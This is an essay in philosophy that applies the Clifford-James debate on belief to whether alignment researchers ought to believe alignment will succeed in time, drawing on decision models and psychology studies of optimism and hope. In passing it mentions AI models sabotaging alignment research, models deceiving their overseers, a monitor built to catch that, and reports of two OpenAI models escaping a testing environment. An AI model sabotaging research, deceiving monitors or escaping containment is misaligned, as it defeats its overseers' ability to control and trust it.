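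Some of the trouble comes from the word "suspend", which philosophers usually apply to several things that McGrath separates in *Being Neutral*. On his account, to suspend judgment is to put it off, as a patient with suspicious spots on her skin might do when a definitive test result is due in a few days. Someone with an inquiring attitude is trying to find the answer. Agnosticism is the neutral counterpart of belief and disbelief, and a person can be agnostic about a question she has no plans to return to. Whether to put off judgment depends partly on whether better evidence is coming, so the present balance of evidence can't settle it alone. McGrath thinks that whether to be agnostic can depend on the evidence alone, and he sees no reason to think otherwise in the cases he considers. James's critics can therefore restate their point as the claim that balanced evidence supports agnosticism.

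### What the agnostic loses

James has a reply that doesn't depend on any of this. People who stay sceptical about religion while waiting for more evidence avoid error if religion is false, but if it is true, they lose the good it offers "just as certainly as if we positively chose to disbelieve". He compares them to a man who hesitates indefinitely to propose to a woman because he isn't perfectly sure she will prove an angel, and who loses her as decisively as if he had married someone else. James concludes that staying sceptical means choosing one risk over another.

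The reply works for religion because James defines the religious hypothesis as the claim that the best things are the eternal things and that we are better off even now if we believe this. The second part makes belief itself the way to the good. The timely-success claim has no such part. If developers align very capable AI systems in time, people who had no opinion and people who predicted disaster will benefit along with the optimists, and if the attempt ends in extinction, having believed in success will not protect anyone.

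The hesitant suitor is also a poor model for belief. He loses the woman because he doesn't propose, and he could have proposed while still unsure what marriage to her would be like. Similarly, a researcher can take a job in the field without being certain of success, though she loses the chance to contribute if she stays out until she is certain.

James suggests another loss, since some evidence may reach only those who meet a hypothesis halfway. He imagines a man who, in the company of gentlemen, makes no advances and believes nobody's word without proof, and so misses the social rewards that a more trusting spirit would earn. Research is somewhat similar, since nobody learns whether a new way of overseeing AI systems works until somebody tries it. Trying it takes time, money and perhaps some enthusiasm, but it need not take conviction, since the chemist in James's essay spends a year testing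 a hypothesis without being convinced of it.

The agnostic might lose the practical benefits of belief. She may give up sooner, work with less energy, or find it harder to persuade colleagues to join her. If so, her doubt could leave other people worse off too. But this is a claim about how belief affects researchers, and it needs evidence beyond James's point that we can lose something by waiting.

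### Forced actions and forced beliefs

James ends his essay with a passage from the English judge James Fitzjames Stephen about people on a mountain pass in whirling snow. They will freeze if they stand still and be dashed to pieces if they take the wrong road, and they don't know whether there is a right one. They have to do something, but they don't have to believe that their path leads to safety. Stephen advises them to "Act for the best, hope for the best, and take what comes", which they could do while thinking their chances poor.

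Many decisions about alignment are forced in this way. A foundation either funds a research proposal this year or doesn't, and a company either trains a more capable model or holds off. Putting off the decision has the same effect, for a while, as deciding against. But both can choose without believing that alignment will or won't be solved in time. Similarly, a juror who can't tell whether the defendant is guilty still has to vote, and she can vote to acquit without believing him innocent. James himself says that judges must decide on the best evidence they can get at the time. He adds that in human affairs generally, the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none.

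He nevertheless ties belief closely to action in a footnote to his complaint about being told to wait for evidence while "acting of course meanwhile more or less as if religion were *not* true". Because belief "is measured by action", James explains, whoever forbids us to believe in religion also forbids us to act as believers would. He accepts that if religious faith called for exactly the same conduct as a purely naturalistic view of the world, it would be "a pure superfluity", and arguing about whether people have a right to it would be a waste of time.

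The complaint in the main text assumes that an agnostic will behave like a disbeliever. That is plausible for religion, since someone with no view about God probably won't pray, but much less plausible for alignment. A person convinced that alignment will fail might abandon technical research and campaign for a halt, or give up altogether. An agnostic can do technical research and also support a halt in case the research fails.

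The footnote creates a further problem for anyone defending belief in timely success. If a researcher who believes in it and one who says she is agnostic do the same work, give the same advice and take the same precautions, then by James's measure they have the same belief. The agnostic needs no permission to believe, because she already does. To avoid this result, a defender of James has to name something that the believer does and the agnostic doesn't.

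Magnus notes that, under James's pragmatism, believing a hypothesis is no different from acting as if it were true "for all purposes". The qualification matters because people who act alike for one purpose often differ for others. The believer and the agnostic might both work on the same training method, but the agnostic has more reason to want a way of stopping the system if the method fails. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recommends work on "control", which means making it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage alignment research. He describes this as a second layer of defence in case researchers fail to solve the other problems in time. Someone who fully believed they would succeed in time would have less use for it.

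So belief may well change conduct, but one of the clearest changes is that the believer has less reason to take precautions, which is an awkward candidate for the good that an agnostic misses. A defender could point instead to greater persistence, but that again depends on whether believers persist longer.

James could also say that belief comes in degrees. He writes that a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis believes in it "to that extent", so on this view an agnostic who works on alignment believes a little in timely success. But then James is permitting something Clifford never prohibited, since Clifford also expected people to act on probabilities.

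### A credence of 0.4

If belief comes in degrees, the researcher can state hers more exactly, for example as a credence of 0.4 that alignment will succeed in time. She then thinks failure is more likely than success, but she doesn't believe that alignment will fail, just as someone who hears of a 40% chance of rain doesn't conclude that the day will be dry. Her credence lies between belief and disbelief, and it can guide her actions.

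This weakens James's claim that leaving a question open carries "the same risk of losing the truth" as answering it. A common way to score a forecast is to take the distance between the credence and the truth (1 if the claim turns out true, 0 if it turns out false) and square it. A lower score is better. Suppose, for illustration, that an optimist has a credence of 0.9 and a pessimist 0.1:

| Credence in timely success | Penalty if alignment succeeds | Penalty if it fails | Average penalty if the chance of success is 40% |
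|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (optimist) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 (agnostic) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 (pessimist) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

If alignment succeeds, the agnostic does worse than the optimist, but her penalty is less than half the pessimist's. If 40% is the right estimate, no other credence has a lower average penalty than hers. James is right that she hasn't escaped risk, since she is sure to be somewhat wrong, but she loses less of the truth than someone who rejected it.

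Two considerations favor James here. First, people may be unable to live by credences. Few of us can tell whether our confidence is 0.3 or 0.4, and it tends to rise and fall with the latest news. Second, full belief ends deliberation, and someone who asks every morning whether her project is hopeless will probably get less done than someone who has stopped asking.

Neither point justifies belief in timely success. A rough credence is enough for most purposes, and a person can remember and act on "less likely than not, but far from hopeless." She can also stop deliberating about what to do without deciding whether it will work. If she commits to a project for two years and sets a date to reconsider, she needn't reopen the question every morning. Settling the question of whether it will succeed would be harmful in a field that changes this quickly. Dalrymple could cut his estimate of extinction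 risk so sharply because he was still willing to revise it. Some people may be unable to commit to anything they don't fully believe in, and James's argument would have more force for them. But it would then rest on a fact about their psychology and wouldn't extend to colleagues who can work with doubt.

### Planning without an answer

Anthropic, the AI developer where Hubinger and Leike work, once published a plan that took no position on how hard alignment is. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says that even the near-term behaviour of AI systems is very hard to predict, and that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. It divides this range into three scenarios:

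- **Optimistic:** existing techniques are already largely sufficient. Anthropic's alignment work would mostly bring forward the benefits of AI, and it might turn to problems such as misuse and shifts in international power.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is possible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would try to identify the dangers and to find and spread safer ways of training.
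- **Pessimistic:** the problem is essentially unsolvable, so people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic would gather evidence of this and sound the alarm.

Anthropic called its response a "portfolio approach", in which it would develop better safety techniques and better ways to measure how safe a system is. The measurements would be useful in every scenario, since they could show that a system was safe or help convince others that the techniques had failed. The company aimed most of its effort at the intermediate scenarios because it thought research would make the most difference there. That is a reason to work as if the problem were hard but solvable, even without believing that it is.

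Separating the scenarios also preserves information that a single credence leaves out. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and certain to succeed, a 50% chance that it is hard, with success 40% likely, and a 30% chance that it is impossible. Her credence in timely success is 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4. Another person gives a 40% chance to the easy case and 60% to the impossible one. His credence is also 0.4, but he should expect new safety techniques to make no difference to whether alignment succeeds. He should instead value research that shows which case is real.

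The beliefs in the 2023 plan are a fair example of neutrality. In McGrath's terms, Anthropic was agnostic about how hard alignment is and was inquiring into it, since it made learning which scenario it was in a top priority. It was less neutral about what to do in the meantime. It warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, and concluded that it should always act on the assumption that it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the optimist. James would recognise this as a choice about which risk to run, though Anthropic chose only a default for action and left the question of fact open.

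A company can divide its research among scenarios, but it can't divide the decision to build in the same way. In the pessimistic scenario, as Anthropic describes it, there is some point past which nobody should develop more capable systems. Anthropic argued in 2023 that it needed to work with the largest models because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off, since safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Each time the company decides to train a more capable model, it chooses one side of that trade-off, and it has to do so before it knows which scenario is real.

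Some critics infer Anthropic's real views from what it builds. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company's "revealed strategy" as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. James's footnote supports judging beliefs by conduct, but Anthropic's conduct fits more than one belief. A company that expected alignment to fail might still build frontier models if it thought that less careful rivals would build them anyway, or that only such models could produce convincing evidence of danger. Anthropic's behaviour does show that it hasn't accepted the pessimistic scenario as established.

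Whether the conduct is wise, however, does depend on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. A developer that suspends judgment can avoid a false belief about the difficulty, but it still risks building the wrong thing.

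Anthropic's statements in 2026 are more definite about its existing models. In an April risk update, Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models, and saw "an achievable path to significant improvement" for at least the alignment failures it had identified in its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, uses graded terms throughout, rating unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in the models it covers as "very unlikely". It lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Someone could accept all these judgments and remain agnostic about much more capable systems.

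People at the company also differ in what they profess. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he believes deeply in "our ability to prevail" and calls the belief that doom is inevitable false. Neither statement strictly predicts success, since people can fail at things they are able to do, and an outcome that isn't inevitable may still be likely. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger was leading alignment science there at the time, so he evidently could do the job without sharing Amodei's confidence.

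## Can one work for alignment without believing it will succeed?

Hubinger's example suggests that people can do alignment work without believing it will succeed. But belief gives those who have it a premise to plan with, and it may keep them going when experiments fail. Someone who suspends judgment has to find a premise and motivation elsewhere.

### Acceptance and the working hypothesis

To accept a claim is to use it as a premise for action, whether or not one believes it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pragmatic arguments, Jeff Jordan gives the example of someone who has seen a fair coin land heads seven times in a row. She may be unable to shake the feeling that tails is due, but she can refuse to rely on it. Jordan thinks people also often accept what they don't believe. He says we have direct control over what we accept but not over what we believe. L. Jonathan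 Cohen discussed the distinction in *Belief and acceptance* (1989). *Believing, holding true, and accepting* (Engel 1998) describes belief as a disposition that can have degrees and acceptance as a practical attitude that depends on context.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. Someone budgeting for a new house, for example, might plan on the builder's highest estimate, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. If a friend then offered her a bet on the final cost, she would use the figure she thinks most likely. Her belief about the cost is the same in both cases, and she isn't pretending when she draws up the budget, since she will borrow money based on it.

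An alignment team can work in the same way. Engineers building a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of deception may accept, while they build it, that the reasoning accurately shows how the model reaches its answers. The people who decide whether to release the model should accept the opposite, and one person may have both roles. Acceptance helps optimists as well as doubters, because a researcher who feels sure that a system is safe can still write the emergency plan on the premise that it isn't.

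It also helps people work together. Bratman thinks plans matter to us because we have limited resources and need to coordinate. Team members who put the probability of timely success at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 can't plan from a shared belief, but they can agree on what to take for granted until the project ends.

A working hypothesis is a claim that someone accepts in order to test it, as James's chemist does when he spends a year on one. A good one makes clear what to do next and which results would be a reason to stop. "People will solve alignment in time" is a poor working hypothesis, because no experiment this year could refute it. "This training method will stop the model from deceiving its overseers on unfamiliar tasks" is much better, and most of the daily work requires only narrow premises like this one. Relying on such a premise for a single purpose is much weaker than the conviction James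 was defending.

### Mill's licence to hope

Acceptance gives a researcher something to plan with, but it doesn't supply any enthusiasm. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that hope could be useful where the evidence is too weak for belief. His subject was God and life after death, in an essay called "Theism" that appeared in 1874, after he died. Jordan has little doubt that Mill agreed with Clifford about belief. Mill called it irrational to believe something because believing it would be pleasant. He set a lower standard for hope, however, and Jordan reconstructs it as two conditions:

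- For all a person knows or justifiably believes, the thing she hopes for could happen.
- She believes that hoping for it contributes to her own happiness or to other people's well-being.

Nearly everyone in the alignment debate meets the first condition for hoping for timely success. Even MIRI's pessimistic estimate leaves some chance of survival. Only someone with a strong argument that alignment is impossible would fail it. The second condition is easy to meet if hope makes a person happier, since she can usually tell whether it does. If she hopes because she thinks it makes her more useful to others, she also needs evidence for that belief under Clifford's principle.

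According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hope, the standard account holds that to hope for an outcome is to desire it and believe it is possible. Hope in this sense is compatible with almost any credence, so a person can hope that alignment succeeds while preparing for it to fail. Mill wanted hopeful people to remember that "we have no ground for more than a hope". But because hope is compatible with such different credences, it gives little guidance about what to do. Two people with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in success may hope for it equally strongly, but they probably shouldn't choose the same work.

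### A choice between two kinds of work

An example with invented numbers shows when belief and suspended judgment lead to different choices. Suppose a researcher can work either on alignment or on slowing AI development, and that alignment is either tractable, meaning research can solve it in time, or not. If it is tractable, a career in alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe by 4 units, and otherwise it achieves nothing. A career spent slowing AI reduces the risk by 1 unit if alignment is tractable and by 2 units if it isn't, because delay is then more valuable.

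Let *p* be her credence that alignment is tractable. On average, research is worth 4*p*, and slowing AI is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*. Research is better when 4*p* > 2 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.4.

An agnostic chooses by this comparison. A believer assumes that alignment is tractable, so the believer compares 4 with 1 and always chooses research. At *p* = 0.5, both choose research, and the belief makes no difference. At *p* = 0.3, the agnostic works on slowing AI, which she values at 1.7, compared with 1.2 for research. By her reckoning, the believer forgoes 0.5 units. A believer who was only fairly confident might notice this, but the firmer the belief, the more often it will lead to the wrong choice when the evidence is poor.

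So far belief can only do harm. Now suppose that people who don't believe alignment is tractable work at 80% effectiveness, whichever job they choose, because doubt saps their energy.

| Credence (*p*) | Research at full strength | Slowing AI at full strength | Agnostic's best choice at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.70 | 1.36 (slowing AI) |
| 0.35 | 1.40 | 1.65 | 1.32 (slowing AI) |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.28 (either) |
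| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.60 (research) |

The believer, who does research at full strength, now does better than the agnostic when 4*p* > 0.8(2 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one third. Between one third and 0.4, the believer chooses the less promising job but makes up for it by working harder. Above 0.4, both do research, and the believer does it better.

The case for belief therefore depends on an empirical claim about morale. If an agnostic is *m* times as effective as a believer, belief is the better choice when *p* is above 2*m*/(4 + *m*). When *m* is 1, doubt doesn't reduce effectiveness and the threshold is the original 0.4. If doubters were half as effective as believers, it would fall to about 0.22.

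Doubting that alignment is tractable is an obvious reason to feel discouraged about alignment research, but much less of a reason to feel discouraged about slowing AI. If doubt reduces effectiveness only in research, the agnostic who works on slowing AI keeps her full 2 − *p*, and belief has no advantage below 0.4.

Using this calculation as a reason to believe is also difficult because a person has to estimate *p* honestly to find out whether belief would help, and then stop using that estimate. She would do better to keep the estimate and find another source of energy, because an agnostic who worked at full strength would do at least as well as the believer at every value of *p*. She can do this only if acceptance, hope or something else can replace whatever energy belief supplies.

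### What perseverance requires

Philosophers who write about "grit", the capacity to persevere with difficult long-term goals, disagree about how much it depends on confidence. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) argue that people often quit because they have lost confidence that further effort will succeed, even though they value the goal as much as ever. A graduate student who leaves academia because her papers keep getting rejected is responding to real evidence about her prospects, not giving in to temptation.

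This seems to support the claim about morale, but Morton and Paul don't conclude that people should believe they will succeed. They reject a view they attribute to the philosopher Berislav Marušić, that a person who sincerely resolves to do something within her power should believe she will do it. They reply that a student who turns down a well-paid job and moves across the country for a doctorate has fully committed herself, even if she is unsure she will finish. They do say that a person must at least believe success is possible. Marušić's view would also be hard to apply to alignment, since no single researcher has the power to make it succeed in time.

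Their own account concerns how much new evidence a person should require before she changes her mind. Because evidence about distant goals is usually inconclusive, they think reasonable people can set this threshold at different levels. Someone committed to a goal may set it higher than an impartial observer would, so that one bad term paper doesn't make her despair. Usefulness can help decide between thresholds that are already reasonable, but it can't be her reason for believing anything, and if the evidence becomes strong enough, she ought to quit.

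This is a modest version of what James wanted, and it would let an alignment researcher discount a failed experiment or a rejected paper for a while. It gives less support to optimism about the whole field, because a researcher's own setbacks are weak evidence about whether alignment is tractable, and she seldom needs to discount them to keep believing that it is. Morton and Paul also think that the right threshold depends on a person's circumstances. People living in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better to respond to bad news quickly. By the same reasoning, a team should respond quickly to signs that a safety method is failing if relying on it could lead to catastrophe.

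Rioux (2021), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, denies that perseverance always depends on confidence. She imagines two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, whose manuscripts were rejected by the same six publishers. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely. Jules gives up, while Gabriel revises his book and sends it out again. Rioux's explanation is that Gabriel thinks more about how good success would be than about the odds against it, and so he prefers a chance of a very good outcome to a high probability of a fairly good one.

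She defends this as rational using Lara Buchak's theory, which allows people to give more or less weight than usual to the chance of a good outcome. In the invented example, the value of each job is its worst result plus the possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the improvement's probability. Suppose a hopeful researcher uses the square root of the probability as her weight. At *p* = 0.3, research is worth 0.55 × 4, or about 2.2, and slowing AI is worth 1 + (0.84 × 1), or about 1.8. The hopeful researcher therefore chooses research, although her credence is the same as that of the agnostic who chose to slow AI.

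Gabriel's hope resembles James's faith more than Mill's hope does, because it changes what he does as well as how he feels. By the ordinary average, the hopeful researcher still forgoes 0.5 units, just as a believing one would. Gabriel mostly risks his own time, so his choice is easier to defend than a similar gamble on a problem that affects everyone.

### Experiments on optimism and hope

The philosophers' examples show that persevering without confidence is intelligible, but not how common it is. Tenney, Logg and Moore's *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015) opens with James's 1882 line that belief is an indispensable preliminary to getting what one desires, and directly tests whether raising people's expectations improves their results.

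In one experiment, 203 people did some practice maths problems online and then received feedback, unrelated to their ability, that led half of them to expect a good score on the real test and half to expect a poor one. The first group expected to get 68% right and the second 47%. They got 45% and 44%, a difference small enough to be chance. Other participants, who knew how the experiment worked, had predicted that the two groups would get 67% and 55%.

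The time limit on each maths problem gave people little chance to persist, so Tenney and colleagues also used a task that people could quit at any time. They asked 310 people to find the cartoon character Waldo in 12 crowded pictures, after telling them at random that they had high or low skill at finding him. The optimistic group searched for 15.0 minutes on average and the pessimistic group for 12.4. The optimists found him only slightly more often, 5.57 times on average against 5.29, and this difference could again be due to chance. Observers had expected a much larger gap, 8.1 against 6.1.

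The pessimists searched for 83% as long as the optimists, close to the 80% in the invented example, but they found 95% as many Waldos. Belief would help at credences above about 0.34 if effectiveness means time spent, but only above about 0.38 if it means results. The second threshold is barely below the 0.4 at which research is the better choice anyway.

We shouldn't read much into the exact figures, because looking for Waldo for fifteen minutes is very unlike working on alignment for years. Small differences in persistence might add up over a career, or a discouraged researcher might leave the field and contribute nothing more to it. Still, the experiments give us reason not to infer that confidence produces better work just because confident people are energetic. Tenney and colleagues point out that natural ability can make people both optimistic and successful.

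Psychologists have also asked whether people persist because they think success is likely or because they think it is possible. *Giving hope a sporting chance* (Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt, 2016) argues that hope arises particularly when people care about an outcome and think it possible but unlikely, while optimism depends on how likely they think it is. In *The Psychology of Hope*, Bury (2017) tested whether this kind of hope keeps people at a task. He gave 92 students up to 25 logic puzzles, none of which had a correct answer among the options. After each puzzle, he told them they were wrong and let them choose whether to continue. Students who had said they were more hopeful of winning a prize attempted somewhat more puzzles and spent somewhat longer on them, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Optimism had no reliable relationship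 with either measure.

A second study with 213 students weakened the contrast. Hope and optimism both correlated slightly with time spent (0.18 and 0.16), and neither correlated with the number of puzzles attempted. Bury had also tried to control how likely students thought they were to succeed by telling them they had got 0%, 20% or 80% of some practice puzzles right. But in the first study, students told they had got none right still put their chance of success at 33% on average, so he couldn't compare people who thought success impossible with people who thought it barely possible.

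Wanting to succeed may also explain persistence. In his first study, how much students wanted to succeed correlated with the number of puzzles they attempted (0.35) and the time they spent (0.33), in both cases more strongly than hope did. Someone who badly wants alignment to succeed may therefore keep working without any particular opinion about the odds. But persistence isn't always a virtue. None of the puzzles had a solution, so the students who gave up first wasted the least time.

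An organisation may be able to get people to persist without changing their beliefs or feelings. Morton and Paul describe a study by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker of the usual finding that men outscore women on tests of spatial reasoning. The gap effectively disappeared when participants had to answer every question, so that those with less confidence couldn't skip any. Committing to a project for a fixed term might similarly keep alignment researchers working when they lack confidence.

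### Advice from within the field

Alignment researchers have been giving one another advice about this for years. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects much of it, including responses to Yudkowsky's post from the same year, "MIRI announces new 'Death with Dignity' strategy". The post is partly a joke, but Yudkowsky is serious in advising readers to aim for a dignified attempt, which they can achieve, instead of setting their hearts on survival, which they probably can't. He thus proposes to protect morale by changing the goal while keeping the low estimate of success.

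Jeffrey Ladish replied with the advice to "play your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing looks for the cards that could still win the game and plays so as to benefit if one turns up. Ladish agreed that winning was unlikely and said that he and Yudkowsky shared a strategy but that their phrases had different connotations. To him, "dying" suggested a terminally ill patient who is peaceful but has stopped fighting, while looking for outs suggested a player who is careful and engaged. His disagreement is about morale, which he tries to improve without asking anyone to think success more likely.

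The card player's reasoning can go wrong when people apply it elsewhere. If he will lose unless one particular card comes next, he should play as if it will come, since nothing he does matters otherwise. But the researcher in the invented example can still achieve 2 units by slowing AI if alignment isn't tractable, and she gives those up by planning as if it were. The reasoning would be sound for her only if she could do nothing useful when alignment isn't tractable.

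Each convenient assumption a plan relies on also lowers its chance of success. Suppose a plan needs alignment to be tractable, developers to adopt the new method and governments to allow enough time, and each has an independent chance of one half. Each assumption may feel reasonable to someone eager to get on with the work, but there is only a one in eight chance that all three hold. Scammell and DivineMango advise readers to start with a post by a writer called Ruby, who warns that any strategy for living with a high risk of doom should keep people in touch with reality, "even if it's uncomfortable".

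Other writers tried to separate their mood from the odds of success. A writer who posts as TurnTrout asked what theorem required him to be glum about a future he expects to be bad. John Wentworth described being drawn to alignment because it looks so hard, much as some people want to climb a cliff with no clear path up it. Long odds may make someone with his temperament work harder, contrary to the assumption that doubters work at 80%.

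Scammell and DivineMango's collection, as updated in April 2023, also included a post by Duncan Sabien, who suggests defining victory as having done the best one could in the circumstances. In a series of essays against guilt, Nate Soares agrees that guilt is useless but says that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". Sabien's attitude is probably easier to live with, but Soares's is better protection against mistaking effort for progress, which matters when deciding whether to go on with a method that isn't working.

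Zac Hatfield-Dodds instead offers a belief that is easier to support. He thinks alignment may be less hopeless than it seems, but he says he is "pretty confident" of something weaker, that at least some of the community's work will prove helpful. This is a version of the contribution claim, so an agnostic can hold it too. Yudkowsky also thinks trying requires some minimum of belief. In an older essay on doing the impossible, he writes that "if something seems impossible, you won't try". Morton and Paul set the same minimum for commitment, which is far weaker than believing that alignment will succeed.

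All of this testimony comes from people who stayed involved with the problem. It shows that some of them keep working without expecting to succeed, but those who despaired and left are less likely to have written about how they cope.

### Catching the belief

Jordan objects to using hope or acceptance to avoid believing. He discusses a person who thinks the evidence for God is too weak for belief but, out of hope, lives as a religious person would. She attends services, gives money and spends her time among believers. Jordan cites work in social psychology, including the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people tend to bring their attitudes into line with their behaviour. He concludes that "belief is catching". If she thinks she ought not to believe, she must keep guarding against the effects of her own way of life, and Jordan doubts that her commitment can stay wholehearted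 while she does so.

Jordan sees the same process as an advantage for people who want to believe. People can't believe at will, but a person can accept a claim and act on it until belief follows. Jordan thinks she can do this without deceiving herself when the evidence for and against the claim is evenly balanced. The process is therefore a problem mainly for someone who agrees with Clifford about belief but still wants to act on hope.

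Research teams have some of the conditions Jordan describes. Their members spend long hours with like-minded colleagues and defend their projects in public, and their salaries may depend on those projects continuing. Someone who joined an alignment team with a credence of 0.3 might find after two years that she can't take failure seriously any more, though no experiment has given her a reason to change her mind. In the invented example, this would stop her from noticing that she should switch to slowing AI.

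But the comparison with religion is imperfect. A worshipper acts as if the central claim of her religion were true, while an alignment researcher mostly acts on narrow working hypotheses that her experiments can refute. Jordan's hopeful worshipper has to work against her own practice to stay undecided, and the precautions this takes would make her half-hearted. The same precautions can make a researcher better, because looking for flaws in her own method is part of her job.

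The belief a team is most likely to pick up from its work is probably a narrow one. Engineers who have spent two years building a monitor on the premise that a model's written reasoning is honest may come to believe that premise, even though they first accepted it only so that they could start. This belief could be more dangerous than general optimism about alignment, because the company may rely on the monitor when it decides what to release. A team whose job is to break safety measures acts on the opposite premise, and its members may become too pessimistic in the same way.

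A company can use this by keeping both kinds of team and letting neither judge its own work. Individual researchers can write down at the start how likely they think success is and what result would make them stop. They may still come to believe the work will succeed, but they will have a record of what they thought beforehand. Such a record is not enough for a decision to release a powerful system. The people who make that decision should not have spent the previous two years acting as if the safeguards worked.

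## Is the choice momentous, and who bears the risk?

James requires a genuine option to be momentous. On the strict reading, this means that the opportunity is unique, the stake is large and the decision is hard to reverse, but he doesn't say whose stake it has to be. A researcher who comes to believe in her own project mostly risks her own time, while a company that releases a powerful model because its staff share her belief risks far more, and most of what it risks belongs to other people.

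### Four decisions

A student deciding whether to train as an alignment researcher stakes several years of her life, which is more than James's chemist does. But she can usually apply again next year, and she can find another job in computing if the work disappoints her, so by James's test her option is trivial. It becomes momentous if she expects very capable systems soon. If people have five years to solve the problem and her doctorate takes four, she probably won't get a second chance to help.

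An alignment researcher choosing between two projects is closer to James's chemist. If she spends a year on a method for detecting deception and it doesn't work, she has lost the year, though her failure may save someone else from trying the same method. Her choice is more momentous when her funding is about to end, or when a developer will rely on her result to release a model.

The head of an AI company deciding whether to train a stronger system has much more at stake, and it is less certain that he can reverse his decision. He can stop the training run or delete the model, but only while the company controls it. Fortune (2026) mentions reports that two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment, so even an unreleased model can have effects outside the laboratory. Deleting a model also doesn't slow down the rivals who sped up in response to it, and he may not recognise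 that the decision has become irreversible until after it has.

A government can lift a halt on AI development, but it can't undo the harm caused by the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would speed up medicine, some people will die during a halt who would otherwise have lived. The chance to halt may also pass, because a government that waits until it needs the tools for a slowdown may not have time to build them. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build such tools, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Still, a mistaken halt is easier to correct than a mistaken decision to carry on, which might leave nobody alive to correct it.

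The outcome is momentous for all four people because the world will probably go through the transition to systems more capable than people only once, everyone's life may depend on it, and some failures would be permanent. But James defines an option as a decision between hypotheses, so his criteria for a momentous option apply to the decision to believe, which is usually easy to reverse. The student can believe in timely success in the spring and give up the belief in the autumn, and she may still be glad she took the degree.

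James himself calls it "a tremendously mistaken attitude" to hold any opinion as though nobody could ever correct it. If every belief should be open to correction, and a reversible decision is trivial, then no decision about what to believe is momentous and his permission never applies, which he can't have meant. On a more charitable reading, whether a decision is momentous depends on what a person permanently loses while she doesn't believe. Someone who turns down Nansen's expedition can change his mind a week later, but the ship will have left. James thinks doubters similarly lose the good that religion offers.

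On this reading, adopting a belief is momentous when a person can get something of great value only by believing, and can't wait. Belief that alignment will succeed in time rarely meets that description, because it is momentous only for someone who would fail to act without it. The student can enrol, and the executive can start or cancel the training run, whatever they think of the odds.

### Deliberating until the ship sails

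In *The Clifford-James Debate*, Berker argues that irreversibility conflicts with James's requirement that the option also be forced. Suppose a researcher must choose whether to believe in timely success, and she asks for more time to think. If thinking longer counts as not believing, she can do that today and believe next month, so her decision is reversible. If it counts as neither believing nor not believing, she can avoid choosing, so the option isn't forced.

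Some options become both forced and irreversible at a deadline. Until Nansen's ship sails, the man he has invited on his expedition can keep thinking and lose nothing. Once it leaves, he has missed the expedition, whether he declined or was still undecided.

Many decisions about alignment have deadlines of this kind, such as the close of a foundation's grant round or the date by which a company has to use the computers it has reserved. Few beliefs have such deadlines, but Magnus describes one in his discussion of James's climber, who can escape from a mountain only by a dangerous leap. Confidence helps her only if she has it when she jumps. An alignment researcher has no single moment like that. If doubt makes her less effective, she gets a little less done each month, and she can avoid next month's loss by changing her mind.

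Those losses could add up over ten years of wondering whether to work on alignment, but a deadline for deciding would prevent that.

### The chemist and the doctor

James's chemist loses only a year if his experiments settle nothing. Barry Marshall, the doctor who swallowed bacteria to show that they cause ulcers, risked his research career, and even if he succeeded, he could expect a career that he later called "more exciting but likely to be financially insecure". The evidence was also mixed. For example, almost all cats carry related bacteria, yet ulcers are not widespread among them. Alexander Klein thinks Marshall needed "stunning confidence" to drink the bacteria under these circumstances.

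Magnus calls Marshall's option momentous, but only the act was hard to reverse, as with the four decisions about AI. Marshall couldn't undo swallowing the bacteria, but he could have dropped the hypothesis a few weeks later if he had stayed well.

The rules of clinical practice kept Marshall from giving ulcer patients antibiotics until he had experimented on himself and published the result. Magnus defends those rules, arguing that medical care should follow the profession's standards and not one doctor's personal beliefs. Marshall's colleagues tolerated his belief, and he risked his own stomach, but the rules didn't let him risk anyone else's. Because he was right, some patients went without a treatment that would have helped them.

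He was presumably as confident in the hypothesis when thinking about a patient as when thinking about himself, but in the patient's case someone else would suffer if he was wrong.

### How sure is sure enough?

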